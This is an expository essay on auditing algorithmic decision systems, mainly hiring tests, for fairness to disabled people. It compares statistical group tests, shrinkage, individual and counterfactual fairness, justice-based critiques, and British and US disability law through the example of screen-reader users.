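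Those figures are enough only to detect total exclusion. An auditor would need about 1,300 disabled applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting that they get interviews at half the general rate. For an impact ratio of 0.8, the number rises to about 9,000, or 180,000 applicants in all. Few employers will ever have that many for one job, so most disability audits have too little data to reliably detect a disparity of that size.

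Testing many groups raises the limit further. A 5% test applied to 2,592 fairly treated groups could produce up to 130 false alarms. Auditors commonly guard against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. If an auditor tested the 63 combinations of difficulties from the American Community Survey this way, a group would need about 388 members, all rejected, before the auditor could report a violation.

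Other methods find more real violations but also raise some false alarms. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) compares several of them in simulations with 1,000 people in 26 equal groups, or about 38 in each. The methods look for gaps wider than a tolerance the auditor chooses, so that a trivial difference in a very large group doesn't count as a violation. Two methods designed for screening flagged many groups that had no violation. A more cautious method found only about 47% of the true violations in one set-up.

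### Counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain

A pass-or-fail test gives the same result for a slight violation and a severe one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which builds on the size-adaptive procedure, replaces that result with a score called "significant excess". The score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. Suppose a group's measured rate is 15 points below everyone else's. If the interval runs from 5 to 25 points below, the significant excess is 5 points. If it runs from 35 points below to 5 above, the score is zero, although the measured gap is the same.

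Developers can average the score over all subgroups to rank models. The paper applies the same reasoning to training with a method called SAFER, which penalises a model mainly for gaps that the data support. Ordinary fairness penalties respond to every measured gap, including those in small groups, where much of the difference is noise. The experiments suggest that penalising this noise makes predictions less accurate. In German Credit, a data set of 1,000 loan applicants, almost no subgroup had a statistically significant gap. When the researchers removed SAFER's significance threshold and strengthened the penalty, the model's prediction error rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, roughly the error of a model that gives everyone a 50% chance. With the threshold in place, the error stayed at about 0.53.

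Across five data sets, SAFER had the lowest prediction error of the methods that cut the average significant excess by at least half, although its lead on German Credit was tiny. The comparison favours SAFER somewhat, because SAFER is designed to reduce significant excess, and a method that narrowed uncertain gaps would improve little on this measure.

A separate experiment shows that the method can miss real gaps. The researchers created artificial groups in which the model correctly approved 70% of deserving people, compared with 85% in a large reference group, and measured how often the test confirmed this true gap of 0.15. Group size here means the number of deserving people in the group.

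| Group size | True gap confirmed |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 9% |
| 30 | about 52% |
| 120 | about 95% |

In groups with no gap, the test falsely detected one about 7% of the time. So for a group of five, the test is hardly more likely to confirm a disparity when the model is unfair than when it is fair.

SAFER therefore does little to close a real gap in a small group, as the paper acknowledges. It uses the same confidence level for every group, so it doesn't explicitly hold small groups to a lower standard, as size weighting does. The practical result is similar, though, because the gap must be much wider in a small group before the model has to change. Disabled people with uncommon impairments are the most likely to be in such groups.

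### Who has to prove fairness

Under the tests described so far, a system counts as fair until the data show otherwise, so a shortage of data favours the developer. Himmelreich and colleagues make that presumption optional. They also replace equality with sufficiency, so a model passes if its accuracy reaches some level $c$ in every group, even if it works better for some groups than for others.

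Their "optimist" presumes that the model is good enough and objects only if accuracy in some group is clearly below $c$:

$$m(G) + 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(G)(1-m(G))}{n_G}} < c$$

Their "pessimist" presumes that it is not, and approves the model only if accuracy in every group is clearly above $c$:

$$m(G) - 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(G)(1-m(G))}{n_G}} > c$$

Suppose a tool should be at least 70% accurate for everyone, and an auditor tests it on 50 disabled people. If it gets 30 to 39 of them right (60% to 78%), the optimist approves the tool and the pessimist rejects it. They agree on any other result. With 1,000 people, the range in which they disagree shrinks to about five percentage points.

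The pessimist's rule gives developers a reason to collect more data about small groups, since that is the only way to narrow the interval. The optimist's rule could discourage this, because a developer who never tests on disabled people will never find a violation. Himmelreich and colleagues checked for this on 18 data sets by gradually including more of the critical group. The optimist's score generally rose, because the model improved with more examples. But they measured accuracy partly on the training data, which tends to overstate it, so the result is only weak reassurance.

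Neither rule is safe for very small groups as written, because both use the standard formula for uncertainty. If the tool is right about all five people in a group, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, and even the pessimistic rule approves the tool. Yet a tool that is only 70% accurate would get all five right about 17% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues criticise the proposal for relying on large-sample results. The pessimistic rule would need an interval that remains valid for small groups, such as a Bayesian one.

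With that correction, the pessimist would refuse nearly every system to protect some small disability subgroup. Himmelreich and colleagues say that the more cautious rule may suit riskier uses. Refusing a system is easier to defend when it decides who gets medical care than when it recommends films. Sufficiency also fits some tasks better than others. A speech recogniser can be good enough for everybody at once, but an employer with 20 interviews and 1,000 applicants has to turn most of them down, and no selection rate counts as enough.

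### Borrowing information from other groups

Auditors can also get a better estimate for a small group by using what they know about others. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage, because it pulls each group's estimate towards a common average. *MESD* (2026), which compares how stable a model's explanations are across subgroups, uses a simple version:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{group's own figure} + (1-w) \times \text{average}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+\lambda}$$

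The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the average gets. With $\lambda$ at 50 and an average selection rate of 2%, a group of five with no interviews gets an estimate of 1.8%, almost the same as the average. A group of 500 with no interviews gets 0.2%, close to its own rate of 0%.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested how well pooling works in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. They trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and treated its performance on 73,988 admissions as the truth. They then drew samples of 5,000 and tried to estimate that performance for 32 combinations of race, age and sex. One sample had 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 patients.

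Their method estimates a group's result from the separate effects of race, age and sex, information about its members' health, and an adjustment for that particular combination. A penalty keeps the adjustments small unless the data support larger ones. This method and two older forms of shrinkage came much closer to the true figures than estimating each group separately did, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The new method's confidence intervals were also up to 20% narrower, and they still contained the true figure at least as often as they should.

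The method gains accuracy by making groups look more alike. When Herlihy and colleagues applied it to commercial speech recognition, it moved the estimated error rate for Black men, the highest of the four groups, towards the average. The estimate moved further when they counted the 105 speakers instead of the 4,282 audio clips, because clips from one speaker are not independent evidence. The same caution applies to disability data, which may include hours of recordings from only a handful of people with dysarthria.

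Social scientists who study overlapping disadvantages often use a similar multilevel model. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt* groups people by sex, age, education and migration background, and defends shrinkage as a way to avoid false positives in small groups. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes an exchange in which Lizotte and colleagues dispute what these models show about intersectional disadvantage, while Evans and colleagues call the concern unfounded.

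Whether pooling is appropriate depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the analyst has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect any particular group to differ from the others. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, describes this assumption as reasonable in many settings for groups defined by one variable, such as patients from different regions. It is a much stronger assumption for groups defined by different variables, such as sex and region.

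Disability often violates this assumption. An auditor who knows that an employer's test works badly with screen readers has good reason to expect blind applicants to fare worse than applicants with diabetes. Pooling the two groups would shift the estimate for blind applicants towards that of a group the barrier doesn't affect.

*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) sets out when pooling pays off. Replacing a group's own figure with the average reduces the expected squared error if

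$$(\theta - \alpha)^2 < v$$

where $\theta$ is the average, $\alpha$ the group's true value and $v$ the variance of its own estimate. Suppose assistive-technology users really have a selection rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the general rate. By this rule, the general rate of 2% is the better estimate as long as there are 22 of them or fewer. For Trewin's five users, then, an auditor who wants the lowest average error should report that they do as well as everyone else, which is false. Shrinkage serves an auditor who wants accurate figures across many groups. It can mislead one who is looking for the single group that a system shuts out.

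Pooling also doesn't remove the uncertainty about a group that has little data, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out. In the hospital study, Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between groups in how often the model missed patients who returned. They conclude that the samples were too small to settle the question, and warn against reading the result as evidence of equal performance.

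Pooling is easier to justify for people who face the same barrier, such as those who take the test with assistive technology or by keyboard. An auditor could also combine data across employers. If 37 employers used the same test and each had a pool like Trewin's, together they would have 185 assistive-technology users, just enough to detect total exclusion. All 37 would have to record who used assistive technology and share the figures.

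### Groups that remain too small to test

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends that auditors treat a group below the limit as unresolved. They should report its size, the measured gap, the confidence interval and the smallest gap they could have detected, so that nobody mistakes a lack of evidence for evidence of fairness. They can then collect more data, combine groups or adopt rules that don't depend on statistical significance. If they suspect harm to a group too small to test, the paper advises them to look for evidence of how the decision procedure works, which features it uses, how the protected attribute could affect the outcome, and what the organisation's documented practice is.

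Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a reason to examine the process even when the numbers are large enough. A model can favour a group on one feature and mark it down on another, so that selection rates are equal even though the model treats the group's members differently. Ferrara's thesis detects this by training a second model to predict people's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. This method needs many people whose group the auditor knows, so it can't be used when there are only five people.

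Direct inspection would be simpler in Trewin's case. The auditor can check whether the scoring formula uses response time, and ask someone who knows the field to take the test with a screen reader. If that person answers correctly and the time penalty alone puts them below the cut-off, the auditor has found the fault without estimating a rate for any group.

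## The case for individual fairness

An auditor can expose the fault in Trewin's test with a single screen-reader user, by comparing that person with someone who knows just as much and answers faster. Individual fairness turns this kind of comparison into a general rule that a system should treat two people alike if they are alike for the task at hand. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues stated the rule mathematically in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), partly because a system can satisfy statistical parity and still treat people badly. An employer might interview the right number of people from a minority but deliberately choose weak candidates, then cite their failure as a reason not to hire from that group.

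### The condition and how a system meets it

The condition applies to every pair of people, $x$ and $y$:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

The decision system $M$ gives each person a probability of each outcome, so $M(x)$ might be a 4% chance of an interview and a 96% chance of rejection. The similarity metric $d$ measures how far apart two people are for this task, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for very unlike people. $D$ measures how differently the system treats them. One choice of $D$ is statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all outcomes. When the only outcomes are interview and rejection, it equals the difference in the chance of an interview. Two applicants who are 0.05 apart under $d$ may then have chances that differ by at most five percentage points.

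The individual fairness condition can't work without probabilities. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian proved that a system that gives only yes-or-no answers will accept one person and reject a near neighbour, unless it gives everyone the same answer. An employer who ranks 1,000 applicants and interviews the top 20 accepts number 20 and rejects number 21. To comply, the employer would have to hold a weighted lottery.

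Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, but it ignores the applicants' abilities. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the organisation set a loss, a number for how undesirable each outcome would be for each person. A computer then finds the system with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition for every pair of applicants. This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

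Suppose the test scores in Trewin's pool are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the employer wants the highest scorers, and the metric is the difference in score. The best lottery gives an applicant with a perfect score a 14% chance of an interview. That chance falls by one percentage point for each point below a perfect score, reaching zero at about 86%. About 280 applicants therefore have some chance at the 20 interviews, which is probably far more randomness than most employers would accept.

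Other versions of the condition, such as the one in *FairExpand* (2025), are looser because they multiply $d$ by a constant $L$. If $L$ is 10, the best applicants' chance rises to 45%, and only the about 90 applicants within 4.5 points of a perfect score have any chance. This makes the system more useful to the employer but protects applicants less, because the condition now allows two people 0.05 apart to have chances that differ by 50 points.

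### What makes it attractive for disability

Trewin suggests individual fairness for cases where disability affects other data in the system, such as the time a person takes to complete a task. An auditor can compare applicants with similar scores and qualifications without knowing which of them are disabled. This matters because many applicants don't disclose a disability, and US law bars employers from asking about one.

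The method also needs no minimum group size. A statistical test of Trewin's shortlist needs a group of about 183, but two people are enough to violate the individual condition. However, the auditor must see the probabilities or scores the system assigns, which a finished shortlist doesn't show.

Where auditors can query the system, Trewin proposes that they probe it with test suites representing a broad range of disabled people. They could submit two invented applications with identical answers, one completed at a typical speed and the other at a screen-reader user's speed, and compare the results. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence, which a pair like this would provide if the results differed. A test suite can't prove that a system is fair, though, because it covers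 only the situations its designers thought of.

### Two applicants who know the same amount

Suppose two of Trewin's applicants, Ana and Ben, each answer 45 of the 50 questions correctly, a score of 90%. Ben takes 40 minutes, while Ana, who uses a screen reader, takes 70. The lottery above gives someone with their score a 4% chance of an interview, but the employer's model counts slow answers as weak and gives Ana no chance.

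If the metric is the difference in score, Ana and Ben are at distance 0, so the system must give them equal chances and the model fails. If the metric gives equal weight to score and time, and counts an hour's difference in time as 1, the distance is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{30}{60} = 0.25$$

The model may then treat them up to 25 percentage points differently, so Ana's rejection counts as acceptable. Trewin warns that a metric can absorb bias in this way through attributes that disability affects, and gives test time as an example.

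Leaving time out of the metric isn't enough if the test also lowered Ana's score. Suppose ten of the 50 questions rely on charts with no text description, so her screen reader has nothing to read aloud. Ben gets nine of them right and Ana gets none. Each gets 36 of the other 40 right. Ana scores 72% and Ben scores 90%, so the metric based on scores puts them 0.18 apart.

| What the metric compares | Distance between Ana and Ben | Can Ben have a 4% chance and Ana none? |
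|---|---|---|
| Score, when Ana could read every question | 0 | No |
| Score and time, when Ana could read every question | 0.25 | Yes |
| Score, when she could not read ten questions | 0.18 | Yes |
| Score on the 40 questions both could read | 0 | No |

Friedler and colleagues explain what has gone wrong by distinguishing the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision-maker wants to know about, from the observed space, which contains the data that stand in for them. In their hiring example, the employer wants to know how well an applicant understands the job but sees only years of experience. The distance between Ana and Ben is 0 in the construct space and 0.18 in the observed space.

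Friedler and colleagues show that an individually fair system is fair with respect to the real quality if distances in the data closely match the true ones, an assumption they call "what you see is what you get". This assumption could hold for nearly all of Trewin's applicants but fail for the five who use assistive technology. That failure would be hard to detect from the metric's average accuracy.

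The alternative assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups barely differ in the quality a score is meant to measure, or that decision-makers should proceed as if they didn't. It supports group comparisons such as statistical parity, but the employer can't use it to identify which scores are wrong. Raising every disabled applicant's score by 18 points would correct the scores of the five assistive-technology users and inflate the other 45.

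### People who are far from everyone else

Statistical distance can never exceed 1, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100 percentage points. So if a person is at distance 1 or more from everyone else, the condition is satisfied however the system treats that person, even if it gives them no chance of an interview and everyone else a 100% chance. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that their version also requires nothing for people who are far apart.

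When the favourable outcome is rare, the condition stops protecting people at much shorter distances. Nobody in the lottery has more than a 14% chance, so the condition allows the system to reject anyone who is at least 0.14 from every other applicant. Loosening the condition weakens protection further. With $L$ at 10, the condition places no limit on how differently the system treats two people who are 0.1 apart.

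Disabled people are especially likely to be isolated in this way if the metric counts features that disability affects. Someone who types by eye movement might take three hours to finish the test and have a long gap in their employment history. There may be no other applicant with similar values for both features, even if several know just as much. These features may also make a model's predictions less accurate, but the gap in protection would remain even if every prediction were correct.

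Having a few similar people nearby doesn't necessarily help. If the five assistive-technology users are close to one another and far from everyone else, the condition requires only that the system treat the five alike, which it can do by rejecting them all. Dwork and colleagues describe a similar loophole in advertising. If most members of a minority are far from the majority under the metric, a hostile company can show them, and anyone close to them, an advertisement designed to drive them away and still satisfy the condition.

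Changing the measure of treatment closes part of the gap. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a measure based on ratios may be better than statistical distance. For two people at distance $d$, one person's probability of any outcome can be at most $e^{d}$ times the other's, where $e$ is about 2.72. At a distance of 0.18, if Ben has a 4% chance, Ana must have at least 3.3%. At a distance of 1, she must have at least about 1.5%. The limit weakens as distance grows but never disappears.

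The ratio rule would make the test much less useful to the employer. In the pool described above, a perfect scorer would have about a 2.5% chance of an interview and someone who scored 50% about a 1.5% chance, so the test would hardly affect who gets one. The employer could again loosen the rule with a constant, but that would disadvantage people far from everyone else.

A better metric can make the condition apply to some people who were isolated under the old one. Ana is close to Ben if the metric compares only the questions she could read, and the eye-movement typist is close to many applicants if it ignores time. More generally, *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) argues that individual fairness is a very weak requirement for some choices of data and metric. It also proves that individual fairness can be manipulated in systems that predict scores, much as a system can satisfy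 group fairness overall while disadvantaging a subgroup.

### Learning the metric from people

Dwork and colleagues considered the metric one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They wanted it to be public and open to revision, and expected that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. But every task needs its own metric, and 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs, far too many for a panel to judge one by one.

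Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, reduces the work by starting from an "arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the task well. Most people find it hard to put a number on how alike two applicants are. It is easier to say whether applicant A is more like B or C. Ilvento's method uses mostly such questions:

1. Choose a reference applicant, $r$.
2. Ask the arbiter "closer to this one or that one?" until all the other applicants are in order of distance from $r$. For 1,000 applicants, this takes roughly 9,000 questions.
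3. Ask for a few numerical distances and use them to estimate the rest.
4. Estimate the distance between any two applicants as the difference between their distances from $r$.

If one applicant is 0.3 from $r$ and another is 0.5, they must be at least 0.2 apart, so the method records 0.2. This estimate can be too low. For example, two people who are both 0.3 from $r$ get a distance of 0, though they might be 0.6 apart. Ilvento points out that underestimates don't break individual fairness, because they only make the system treat people more alike than it has to. Overestimates are dangerous because they permit differences in treatment that the arbiter would reject. Adding more reference applicants makes the estimates more accurate, and a learning step extends them to people the arbiter has never seen.

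The main version of this method assumes that the arbiter is consistent and that several arbiters would agree. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng et al., 2026) drops the numerical questions and allows for mistakes, which it assumes are more likely when the two distances are nearly equal. Its algorithm looks for the weighting of people's features that best explains the answers. The paper tests the algorithm on artificial data and on real data about employment, credit card default and diabetes. Models trained to be fair under the learned metrics were almost equally fair under the true metrics, with a difference of less than 1% on the paper's fairness score.

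The researchers simulated all the human answers in these experiments, using a randomly generated "true" metric of the form their algorithm assumes. For one artificial population of 120 people, they used more than 400,000 answers. The algorithm also leaves out the tenth of people with the most extreme data when it calculates its starting point, though it uses everyone's data later.

A metric of this form would work poorly for Ana's test. If the data don't record who uses a screen reader, an extra half hour must count the same for everybody. If they do, the metric can subtract only one fixed allowance for all screen-reader users. The arbiters have a similar problem. Ilvento gives the example of a student who took a year away from school, which an arbiter can't judge without knowing whether the student was ill or suspended. So the people who build the metric may need to know about disability,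 even though the finished audit needs no disability label.

Other researchers try to manage with less information. *FairExpand* handles cases where only some pairs have similarity judgements. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) describes methods that use an "oracle" instead of a metric to identify unfair decisions. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) lists recent techniques for proving that a deep-learning model is individually fair. Such a proof is only as good as the metric it uses. If the metric includes test time, the model could reject Ana and still be certified as individually fair.

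### Imagining the applicant without the disability

Counterfactual fairness replaces the comparison between two real people with a comparison between a person and an imagined version of the same person. The decision should be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to a different group:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = 1 \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = 1 \mid x, a)$$

The right-hand side is the chance of a favourable decision for a person with data $x$ in group $a$. The left-hand side is that person's chance if they had been in group $a'$ and everything that follows from membership had changed too. Deleting the word "blind" from Ana's application wouldn't be enough, because her slow time and low score would remain. The auditor needs a causal model that predicts what her time and score would have been in group $a'$.

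This approach addresses the right problem, the test's effect on Ana's result, but it is unclear which version of Ana to imagine. If she had never been blind, her education, career and knowledge of the job might all have been different. It would be more useful to imagine her still blind but taking an accessible test. That changes the barrier instead of the impairment, in line with the social model of disability, and the employer could check the prediction by giving her such a test.

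*It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) points out that under causal definitions, what counts as fair depends on which features an analyst holds fixed, and that critics have questioned whether anyone can build a causal model that properly represents a social category. Such a model is even harder to build for disability, because an auditor can infer little about the effects of dyslexia or chronic pain from the effects of blindness on a test.

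White's doubts concern the broader proposal by Altman and colleagues to compare people's lives under different designs. White sees a further problem with the choice of alternatives. An algorithm may look fair compared with recruiters prejudiced against applicants with a disclosed disability, but the auditor should also compare it with recruiters who have had disability awareness training. The more such alternatives there are, the less evidence supports each comparison. White also questions whether a benefit to one person can make up for harm to another. Counterfactual fairness avoids some of these problems because it concerns one decision and doesn't add up harms across people. But it still depends on predicting what would have happened to a particular person, and people with rare impairments provide little data for that.

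### Whether treating similar people alike is enough

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), Fleisher argues that individual fairness can't define fairness, though it may be a useful tool alongside others. One of his four criticisms is that a system can treat everyone alike and still treat them unjustly. A college that rejects every applicant satisfies the condition, yet capable students can rightly complain. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* makes the same objection. In Ana's case, the employer could remove the violation by cutting Ben's chance to zero. The condition allows this, although an employer who wants good staff has a reason not to do it.

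Fleisher's second criticism is that arbiters have implicit biases, so their mistakes may all point the same way. Olson and colleagues' algorithm can average out random errors but cannot detect a prejudice that all its arbiters share. If none of them has used a screen reader, they may all mistake a slow answer for weak knowledge. Ilvento treats the choice of arbiters as a social question and asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should select some of them. The choice would be difficult for disability, since a blind arbiter may know no more than a sighted one about how a test affects someone with a tremor.

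Fleisher also argues that the metric depends on earlier moral judgements. In his example, two college applicants are alike except that one comes from a wealthier family. A metric that ignores wealth puts them 0.01 apart, so a system that scores them 0.9 and 0.7 is unfair. Someone first has to decide that wealth shouldn't count. Someone also has to decide whether test time should count, and for some jobs the answer isn't obvious. An emergency call handler may need to work fast, but the relevant speed is what an applicant could reach with suitable equipment.

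The last criticism is that some values have no common scale. Suppose an employer can't decide between an applicant with deep knowledge and one with long experience of supporting clients. If a slightly higher test score for one wouldn't settle the matter, the two were not tied. Fleisher concludes that for tasks like this, no single number can represent how similar people are.

These criticisms are strongest against individual fairness as a complete definition of fairness. They matter less to an auditor with a narrow question, such as whether a model penalises correct answers for arriving late. Most people could agree on the metric for that question, and comparing Ana with Ben would be enough to answer it.

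### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Individual and group fairness seem to conflict when raising one group's selection rate leads an organisation to treat similar people from different groups differently. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues that they don't conflict in principle. The disagreement is usually about what caused the difference in the data. If two people have the same exam score but one took the exam in a second language, that person may be better qualified, and a similarity metric can account for this. In another of the paper's examples, a college decides that adversity has lowered one group's scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, by an average of 100 points. It then treats a score of 1,500 from that group as similar to 1,600 from another.

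Dwork and colleagues worked out when individual fairness also guarantees statistical parity. If the members of two groups are paired to make the average distance within pairs as small as possible, then under statistical distance, the groups' selection rates can differ by no more than that average. If the assistive-technology users were 0.18 from their closest matches, their selection rate could be up to 18 percentage points lower than everyone else's. Since the overall rate is 2%, all of them could be rejected. A corrected metric that put them at distance 0 would require their rate to equal everyone else's.

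Binns's argument is convincing in principle, but his SAT adjustment relies on a group average, and the effect of an inaccessible test varies too much between disabled people for an average to be reliable. Dwork and colleagues combine the two aims differently, by enforcing parity between groups while requiring similar treatment within each group. They left open how to do this for groups that overlap, as disability groups usually do.

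Binns also questions whether individual fairness is really individual. Anyone with the same recorded features gets the same result, so the system in effect sorts people into very small groups. An applicant who scored 72% in 70 minutes because the charts were unreadable would look identical to one who worked slowly and didn't know the answers, though a person could tell them apart by asking what had happened.

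### Testing the approach with disabled people

Trewin's paper makes a proposal but doesn't report a trial of it. Olson and colleagues' experiments show that an algorithm can recover a metric when simulated arbiters answer hundreds of thousands of questions. Because the arbiters were simulated, the experiments don't show whether real arbiters can judge similarity between people with different disabilities.

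A trial could start with a single test like the one Trewin describes. Researchers would recruit people who use different kinds of assistive technology and people who use none, then separately measure each person's knowledge in a format that suits them. Arbiters, some of them disabled, would judge similarity from the original test results. The approach would pass if the arbiters rated people with equal knowledge as similar, including people with impairments the arbiters had not encountered before. It would also have to work better than simpler remedies, such as ignoring response times. Dwork and colleagues note that auditors can check individual fairness against data the system does not have, so the separate measure of knowledge could serve as the standard.

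The most expensive part of this trial would be assessing each participant's knowledge without the original test's barriers. An employer who could do that for every applicant could use the results to choose whom to interview.

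## The case for removing barriers for each person

If Trewin's employer has an accessible way to measure what Ana knows, it can give her that test and mark her answers without working out how similar she is to Ben. Many accessibility researchers and disability lawyers start from the principle that when a disabled person can't take part in something as others do, the organisation responsible should change it until they can. This may also make selection rates more equal, though that isn't the aim.

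On this view, one person can show that a barrier exists. An auditor who watches Ana take the test will notice that the charts have no text descriptions, a fault that would affect any other screen-reader user.

### Designing for people far from the average

The Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, directed by Jutta Treviranus, has applied this thinking to AI. The centre calls disabled people "statistical minorities by definition" and argues that AI serves them less well because developers optimise it for the typical case. It also warns that evaluators who judge harm statistically will dismiss harm to disabled people as "anecdotal or statistically insignificant". Harm to the five assistive-technology users in Trewin's pool, for example, could be dismissed this way.

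The words "by definition" are an overstatement. About a quarter of people in Britain are disabled, and someone with a bad back may take an online test the same way as everyone else. The description is much more accurate for people with uncommon impairments or unusual ways of working.

Inclusive designers plan for people's differences from the start and offer several ways to do a task, because no single design suits everyone. Trewin and colleagues give the example of a deaf applicant who is the first person to apply to an organisation through a sign language interpreter. A screening model trained on the current workforce has no examples of successful employees who work this way, and will probably rank the applicant low. An auditor can't calculate a meaningful selection rate from one applicant, but the employer can examine what the job involves. If it calls for "verbal communication skills"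 because staff deal with clients, someone who can do that through an interpreter meets the requirement.

### Justice instead of fairness

Some disability scholars think that even this is too narrow. Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What Is the Point of Fairness?*, share many of Trewin's concerns but argue that researchers should aim for justice, by which they mean changing the social arrangements that put disabled people at a disadvantage. They take four criticisms of fairness from the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann:

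- It tries to raise the position of disadvantaged people without addressing the privileges of others.
- It needs well-defined traits, so that a system knows what to do with them.
- It has usually dealt with one identity at a time, although many people face several kinds of oppression that interact.
- It looks for disadvantage in particular settings, such as job applications, although the same norms follow a person through every part of life.

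Their first case study is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and movements. Researchers train it on children who already have a diagnosis, among whom girls and ethnic minorities are under-represented. A fairness reviewer might therefore ask for more varied training data. Bennett and Keyes argue that better data would still leave doctors, now backed by software, with the power to decide who counts as autistic, and would give patients even less say. They also doubt that an earlier diagnosis always helps a child, because the label can lead to harmful therapies.

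The second case is computer vision for blind people. Object recognition often misses household items that are more common in poor or non-Western homes, and developers could fix that with more pictures. But Bennett and Keyes also worry that such tools shift judgement from the blind person to a commercial product, whereas a white cane leaves it with the user. They worry too that the tools make surveillance technology look benign and imply that sight is better than other ways of making sense of the world.

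These are arguments about what could go wrong, and the paper doesn't measure how often it does. They are most persuasive on whether to build a system at all. A group fairness metric can't answer that question, because a diagnostic tool could be equally accurate for every group and still do harm. In Trewin's example, Bennett and Keyes's approach would mean asking why an online test decides who gets an interview, and who chose the test. Making the test accessible wouldn't help a blind applicant who never had accessible textbooks at school.

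The argument is less helpful to an employer who has to choose a test, because Bennett and Keyes don't offer a way to tell whether a particular design is just. Their distrust of diagnosis is also in tension with British equality law, which protects people who have an impairment. An autistic employee who wants quieter working conditions may therefore find a formal diagnosis very useful.

### What British law requires

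Binns and Kirkham set out the British duties in detail, and most of them concern one person's circumstances. The duty to make reasonable adjustments has two parts:

1. The disabled person shows that a rule or practice, a physical feature, or the lack of an aid puts them at a substantial disadvantage compared with people who are not disabled.
2. The organisation must then take whatever steps are reasonable to remove the disadvantage.

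For Ana, the practice is the timed test with unlabelled charts, and the disadvantage is the ten questions she couldn't read and the extra half hour. The employer could add text descriptions and stop scoring response times, or have someone ask her the questions in person. The employer is responsible for finding a solution, so Ana doesn't have to propose one.

The legal standard for a "reasonable" adjustment is stricter than the everyday word suggests. Courts decide objectively what is reasonable, with the aim of including disabled people, and have sometimes required expensive changes. An adjustment can be reasonable even if it will probably fail, as long as there is "just a prospect" that it will work. But the organisation chooses the method, and one court accepted that an employer had met its duty to make adjustments by moving an employee to another post against their will.

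An employer has to act only if it knows, or ought to know, that a particular person is disabled, but service providers and public bodies have an anticipatory duty, which means they must plan for disabled people they have never met. A bank with an automated loan application should make it work with screen readers before any blind customer applies. The duty doesn't require them to change the nature of a service, so a restaurant doesn't have to start a takeaway for someone who can't eat on the premises. Binns and Kirkham infer that a company whose service is intrinsically based on AI probably doesn't have to offer an alternative without it.

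British law also prohibits discrimination arising from disability, which means treating someone unfavourably because of something that results from their disability, unless the organisation can show that the treatment is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Ana's slow time results from her disability. She wouldn't have to compare herself with Ben or anybody else, and the slow time need only have had more than a trivial influence on her rejection. The employer must have known, or been in a position to know, that she was disabled, but needn't have realised that her disability caused the slow time. Courts have interpreted the causal link broadly. In one case, a wheelchair user won an appeal after his employer dismissed him for racist remarks, which he said he had made in anger at its failure to provide adjustments.

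Ana can claim indirect discrimination even if the employer didn't know she was blind. Statistics can help her show that the test disadvantages blind people, but she isn't required to provide them or to explain why the disadvantage arises. The table compares her options.

| Claim | What Ana would have to show | Must the organisation have known, or been able to know, that she is disabled? |
|---|---|---|
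| Failure to adjust, against an employer | The test put her at a substantial disadvantage and the employer didn't take reasonable steps | Yes |
| Failure to adjust, against a service provider | The same, for a service such as a loan application | No |
| Discrimination arising from disability | Her slow time contributed to her rejection and resulted from her disability | Yes |
| Indirect discrimination | The test puts blind people, including her, at a particular disadvantage | No |

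None of the four requires a selection rate, though the employer could defend the last two by justifying the test.

The law also lets organisations treat disabled people more favourably than others. If an employer gave only women extra time on a test, men could normally complain of sex discrimination, but if Ana gets extra time because of her disability, Ben can't complain of disability discrimination. The UK's highest court held in 2004 that the law "necessarily entails an element of more favourable treatment". Under statistical parity, however, a surplus of disabled interviewees is as much a violation as a shortage.

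### The American rule on tests that screen people out

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) contains a duty to accommodate and a separate rule about tests. Its official text, on the US government's publications site govinfo, requires employers to make reasonable accommodations to the "known" limitations of a qualified applicant unless this would cause undue hardship. Employers also may not reject applicants because they would need an accommodation.

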